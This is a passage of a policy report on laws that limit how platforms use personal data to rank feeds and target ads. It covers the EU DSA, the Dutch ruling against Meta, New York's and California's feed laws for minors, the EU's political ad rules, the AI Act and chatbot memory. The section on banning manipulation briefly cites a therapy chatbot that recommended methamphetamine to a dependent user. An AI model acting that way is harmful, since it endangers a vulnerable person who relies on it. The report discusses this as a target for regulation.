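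| DSA, advertising | Profiling of minors; profiling based on sensitive data | Known minors; everyone | Default | In force |
| EU political advertising regulation | Personal data without separate consent | Everyone | Default | In force |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Stored data about the user | Under-18s | Default, unless a parent consents | Starts 25 January 2027 |
| California's SB 976 | Much the same as in New York | Under-18s | Default, unless a parent consents | Mostly allowed to take effect; challenged in court |
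| China's rules on recommendation | Personal characteristics | Everyone | On request | In force |

Article 38 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests or behaviour. The rule also covers large online shops. In September 2023 the EU's General Court refused to suspend it for Amazon, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon’s obligation to offer recommender systems*. A customer could ask such a shop to stop using her records to choose which products to show her, but the shop may keep doing so until she asks.

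The DSA's advertising limits apply without users having to request them. Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* describes the ban on targeting ads by profiling that uses sensitive data, such as race, religion or health. This ban does not cover data about a user's habit of impulse buying at night. A second ban, quoted in Prighter's *Article 28 Online protection of minors*, covers all profiled ads to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Platforms need not collect extra data to determine whether a user is a minor, so a fourteen-year-old who claims to be thirty may still get profiled ads.

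China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law and its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give users a similar right to refuse. Services of any size must offer either recommendations that do not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags a service has attached to them, but a harmless-looking tag that remains may reveal the same information as a deleted one.

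### The Dutch case against Meta

A right to refuse profiling is of little use if the choice is hard to find or does not last. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed in the EU, but switched back to the profiled one after the user closed the app, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, objected that Meta hid the option behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. The group complained to the Irish regulator, then sued in Amsterdam shortly before the Dutch elections of October 2025.

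The court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court reasoned that moving between sections of an app is not a decision to undo an earlier choice, and that making people choose repeatedly wears them down. It ordered Meta to preserve the choice when users reopen the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the pages where it was not. Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although some 4 per cent of users did not get them until mid-March.

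Meta appealed but withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, and plans to contest that finding in full proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that maximum after 100 days. Based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, Meta takes in that amount in under an hour. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act*, which for Meta would be almost $10 billion. But Fabbri found that, as of July 2026, the Commission had not officially interpreted what an accessible option requires.

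The orders apply only in the Netherlands, and in May 2026 Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The appeal court did not rule on the missing features because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to them, so the orders might still allow a platform to make the option easy to find but unpleasant to use.

Switching off profiling can make YouTube unpleasant to use. In a complaint to the Belgian regulator, EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that people who do so get a blank screen and lose their watch history. An information cap does not require this. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's feed without profiling shows videos that are popular in the user's region.

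### How many people opt out

Few figures exist on how many people use these options. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to measure how often users switch to a feed without profiling. In a YouGov poll reported by The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*, 61 per cent of people in France, Germany and Ireland wanted platforms to stop profiling by default. Far fewer may act on that preference. About a quarter of the American X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand, even though it is only one tab away from the other feed.

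Opting out also doesn't create pooling, because a platform can keep one policy for people who refuse profiling and another for everyone else. It still gains by exploiting weaknesses it finds in the second group. A default cap also covers people who never change the setting, which matters if compulsive users, who most need the cap, are less likely than others to opt out.

### New York's definition of an addictive feed

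The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), which became law in 2024, limits the information about minors that their feeds can use by default. The act defines a feed as "addictive" if the feed selects or ranks users' posts even partly based on information associated with the user or the user's device. This definition doesn't require proof that the feed is addictive in the ordinary sense.

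There are several exceptions. A feed may show posts from accounts the user subscribes to, answer a search, play the next item in a series, or follow the user's privacy and accessibility settings. It may also use information that is not persistently associated with the user and does not concern earlier interactions with posts. A platform could probably rank posts differently after midnight if it ignored who was reading. A separate rule bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent consents.

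This rule is much stricter than requiring a minimum group size. A platform that put a million teenagers into one cohort and ranked posts for that cohort would apparently still break it, because the cohort label would be stored information about each teenager. The exception for subscriptions is looser, because a teenager's subscriptions could preserve the influence of an earlier personalized feed, as followed accounts did on X.

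The final rules, published in July 2026, apply to platforms whose users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on addictive feeds, measured over six months, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). An app whose users spend ten minutes of every hour on such a feed would not be covered. The state can seek up to $5,000 per violation. The law also bars platforms from making the service worse for users who cannot get the personalized feed, except as compliance requires, which closes a gap the Dutch court left.

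To protect minors by default, a platform has to know which users are minors. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) lists the permitted checks, which include official ID, images or video, and cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers. The checks apply to users who claim to be adults, so a law meant to limit personal data makes many adults hand over more of it. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that needs no government ID and to delete the evidence immediately, with exceptions for legal compliance. Companies must also keep a record of each user's age status for at least five years.

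California's SB 976, also passed in 2024, defines addictive feeds in much the same way and requires minors' accounts to be private by default unless a parent agrees otherwise. It initially covers only users a company actually knows to be minors. As passed, it requires companies to determine users' ages from January 2027.

### Is a personalized feed free speech?

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block SB 976. It argues that the law gives the government power over how people share legal speech, and that its age checks endanger families' privacy. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that on 9 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the restriction on feeds. The court also upheld the rule on private accounts. But it blocked a requirement to hide the number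 of likes on posts by default, and sent the case back to the lower court, so the law could still be struck down.

The dispute is about whether a feed is the company's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. This distinction favours information caps, because the more a feed depends on data about the user, the less it resembles an editor's judgment. A cap also restricts data without singling out any subject or opinion. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the same court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, so a law that limits data will not necessarily survive a legal challenge.

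Courts have recently become somewhat more receptive to such laws. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an injunction against another California law, which regulates how platforms collect and use minors' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026).

### Political advertising in the EU

The EU has stricter rules for political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, anyone targeting political ads online may use only personal data collected from the person concerned, who must have given explicit consent for that specific purpose. The regulation bans profiling with sensitive data, even with consent, and bans targeting people who are more than a year below voting age.

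The EU's rules still allowed advertisers to show the same political ad to everyone, but Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google said the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale. Meta called the requirements unworkable and also ended ads on social issues, which affected charities and campaign groups as well as parties.

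It is hard to say how much the limit on targeting contributed to the companies' withdrawal, because the regulation also requires labels, records of who paid, and an archive of ads, even for untargeted ads. Since targeting makes most political messages only modestly more persuasive, the ads would probably have kept most of their effect under the data limit alone. The withdrawal removed untargeted ads as well, but ordinary political posts remain in feeds that are still ranked partly by personal data. Losing a cheap way to reach voters hurts a new party with few followers more than an established one with a large following.

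### Banning manipulation itself

Other rules prohibit manipulation without restricting what data a system can use. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover effects as well as aims, so a company could not defend itself by showing that nobody planned the behaviour.

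The therapy chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a dependent user would be a plausible target for enforcement. The midnight offer probably would not be, because tiredness is not a listed vulnerability and buying one unwanted saucepan is not significant harm. Even in a stronger case, the authorities would have to show that the system impaired someone's judgment and led to a decision that person would not otherwise have made, which researchers struggle to establish in controlled experiments.

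A limit on data is easier to check than a ban on manipulation. An auditor can open two accounts that follow the same people, give them different viewing histories, and compare their feeds. If the feeds differ consistently, the platform is probably using the histories. The auditor does not have to decide whether the difference is manipulative. For the same reason, the limit also restricts a feed that uses someone's history to recommend good cooking videos, and it misses manipulation that works on everyone, such as Uber's arbitrary earnings targets. A ban on manipulation can allow the cooking videos and cover the earnings targets, so legislators have good reason to want both. China's rules on algorithms already combine the right to refuse personalization with a ban on models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

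The DSA lets the European Commission act on harm without proving that any particular person was manipulated, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalized recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It reached a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Because these cases target several features at once, they will not show how much of the harm came from personal data.

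### What young people could lose

Hales and Hawkins (2026) argue for keeping some personalization in *Personalization and Youth Online*. They work for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. In their examples, personalization helps a rural teenager find other people who write science-fiction games, and helps another find reliable information about a health question that would be hard to raise at home. A maths app gives extra practice to a pupil who is stuck, and a streaming service learns to offer captioned videos to someone who is hard of hearing. They add that platforms need some data to recognize a thirteen-year-old and filter out harmful content.

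These examples are only illustrations, and New York's law would not affect several of them. The maths app does not rank other users' posts. The teenager who needs captions can choose an accessibility setting, and the law lets platforms remove harmful material in good faith. Search would still work, so the loss would fall mainly on young people who do not know what to search for, such as the game writer who has never heard of the community that would welcome her. A parent could consent to a personalized feed, but that is little help to a teenager who is hiding the question from her parents.

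Personal data could also help a service notice distress. *The AI Personalization Safety Debate*, from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), describes the argument that a teenager using a phone at two in the morning may be anxious or lonely, and that a system that knows the teenager's habits could suggest a break. A seller could use the same signal to time an offer. FOSI also warns that late-night use may just be friends talking, and that companies paid for attention have little incentive to tell anyone to log off.

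### Chatbots and their memories

Most of these laws were written for feeds and fit chatbots badly. New York's definition covers media "generated or shared by users", so it does not cover an answer that an assistant writes from its memory of a teenager. Article 38 of the DSA would apply only if the service were a very large platform or search engine and the answer counted as a recommender system's output.

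Newer rules mostly regulate how chatbots behave. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, follow a protocol when users mention suicide, and remind minors to take breaks, but it does not limit what they remember. The rules that China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 for chatbots that imitate people do cover user data. They would let users delete their conversations and require companies to get separate consent before training models on them. Neither provision would stop an assistant from using a memory that the user has not deleted.

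General limits on minors' data might reach further. Hales and Hawkins describe a 2026 South Carolina law that restricts a covered service to the data needed for the parts of the service a minor has "knowingly engaged" with. Proposals in Kansas and Georgia that year would have set similar limits. If such a rule applied to an assistant, the assistant could use what a teenager said about a bad day to answer her in that conversation, but the company would find it much harder to justify storing the remark and using it a month later to choose what to sell her.
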